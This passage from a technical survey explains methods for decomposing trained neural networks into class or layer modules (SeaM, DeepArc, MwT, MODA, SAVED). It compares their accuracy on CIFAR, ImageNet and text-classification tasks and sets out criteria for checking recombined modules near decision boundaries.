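SeaM can also stop a new network from inheriting some of the original's weaknesses. Attackers can alter images slightly so that a public network misclassifies them, and private networks fine-tuned from it often misclassify the same images. Qi and colleagues used SeaM to remove about half the weights of two ImageNet networks before fine-tuning them on five new tasks. The resulting networks misclassified 16% of the altered images, compared with 73% after ordinary fine-tuning, and were almost as accurate on unaltered ones. Lower fidelity to the original is an advantage here, but the attacks targeted the original network, so the test doesn't measure how well the new networks resist attacks designed for them.

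*DeepArc* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides a network by depth instead of by class. Each module is a run of consecutive layers that represent inputs in similar ways. According to *NeuSemSlice* (2024), DeepArc records how similar each layer's activations are for each pair of inputs, then checks whether neighbouring layers give similar patterns. Developers can remove layers that appear redundant and retrain only the others when their data changes. Ren and colleagues report faster training with similar accuracy. As *NeuSemSlice* points out, DeepArc can't remove redundant neurons inside the layers it keeps. Its modules also can't recognise a class by themselves, so they help with maintaining a network but not with recombining classes.

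### Training a network to be modular

Cutting a trained network into modules is difficult because ordinary networks share many weights between classes. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) introduced a method, MwT, that forms the modules during training. It attaches masks to the convolutional layers and trains the masks along with the weights.

MwT normally retrains the combined modules for each new task. When Ngo and colleagues skipped that step, classifiers built from MwT's CIFAR-10 modules averaged 47.9% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a standard network. The drop shows how much MwT depends on retraining, but 47.9% isn't the accuracy a developer would get by following the full method.

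Ngo and colleagues' own method, MODA, avoids masks during training. Its three added losses treat a layer's activations on each input as a vector:

- Affinity loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between inputs of the same class.
- Dispersion loss is the average cosine similarity between inputs of different classes.
- Compactness loss is the average sum of the activations. It has a weight of 0.3, while the other two have a weight of 1.

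Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (3, 1) and (2, 0) on two photos of cats and (0, 2) on a photo of a dog. The similarity between the two cat photos' activations is 0.95, and the similarity between the first cat photo's and the dog photo's is 0.32. Reducing the second neuron's activation on the first cat photo to zero would raise the similarity between the cat photos to 1, lower the first cat photo's similarity to the dog photo to 0, and shrink the total activation, so all three losses would fall.

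After training, a neuron joins a class's module if it is active on at least 90% of that class's training images. Ngo and colleagues combined modules from VGG16 into classifiers with anywhere from two classes to all of them:

| Method | When the modules form | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, uncut | – | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GradSplitter | After training | 94.7% | 47.3% |
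| INCITE | After training | 73.8% | 39.0% |
| MwT, without retraining | During training | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| MODA | During training | 94.5% | 78.2% |

MODA increased training time by 33% on average, and it doesn't always produce small modules. In ResNet18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, each module kept 98–99% of the network's weights, so we would expect good accuracy. Even when the modules are small, they show only that training can separate the classes, and we can't infer from them whether an ordinary classifier already did so.

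### Checking decisions near the boundary

Lee and colleagues argue that test accuracy is too weak a check on any set of modules. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. Lee and colleagues expect changes in behavior to appear mainly near the decision boundary, where slightly altering the input changes the predicted class. To find inputs near the boundary, they use the margin, which is the original network's highest score minus its second highest. For example, scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0 give a margin of 0.2.

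They call a network decompositional if its modules meet three requirements:

| Requirement | Threshold in the experiments |
|---|---|
| The recombined modules rarely disagree with the original on inputs with a margin of at most κ | At most ε = 10% disagreement, with κ set to select the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins |
| No two modules overlap too much | Shared parts are at most γ = 0.5 of all parts in either module |
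| Every module is smaller than the original | It drops at least η = 30% of the parts |

The overlap limit is fairly loose, since two modules that each keep half of the network can share two thirds of their parts and still pass.

Their procedure, SAVED, has four stages:

1. Make one copy of the network per class. Each copy outputs the score for its class and the highest score among the other classes, so the predictions don't change yet.
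2. Alter inputs until the predicted class changes. Then repeatedly halve the gap between the versions on either side of the change to get inputs very close to the boundary, and add these to the ordinary data.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask over whole neurons or channels for each copy. In the main experiments, each mask removes half of them.
4. Recombine the modules by choosing the class with the highest score, then check all three requirements.

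BERT-small passed on the 14-topic task described earlier, because its disagreement was only 5.2%, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error. On the four-topic news task, it met both structural requirements but failed because its disagreement was 21.3%. The two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed, which Lee and colleagues attribute to features that the classes share. Masks over whole neurons or channels changed too many decisions, while masks over single weights left the modules nearly identical.

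Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions, a broad claim given that one of the two language tasks failed. They suggest that each topic in the four-topic task covers a wider range of texts and is therefore harder to fit into a module of the same relative size. They acknowledge that the two text datasets also differ in other ways.

The test doesn't limit disagreement on the other 80% of inputs. A small margin is also only a rough sign that an input is near the boundary, and the allowance for sampling error doesn't cover this imprecision. Developers should therefore also measure agreement on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs.

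A set of modules can also pass when some of its modules are bad. In the BERT-small network that passed, disagreement for individual modules ranged from 1.7% to 50.7% on small-margin inputs. The recombined classifier still worked because the other modules' scores could make up for one module's mistakes. If a developer moves the worst module into another classifier, those other modules are no longer there to compensate, so each module needs testing alone and again with the modules in its new classifier.
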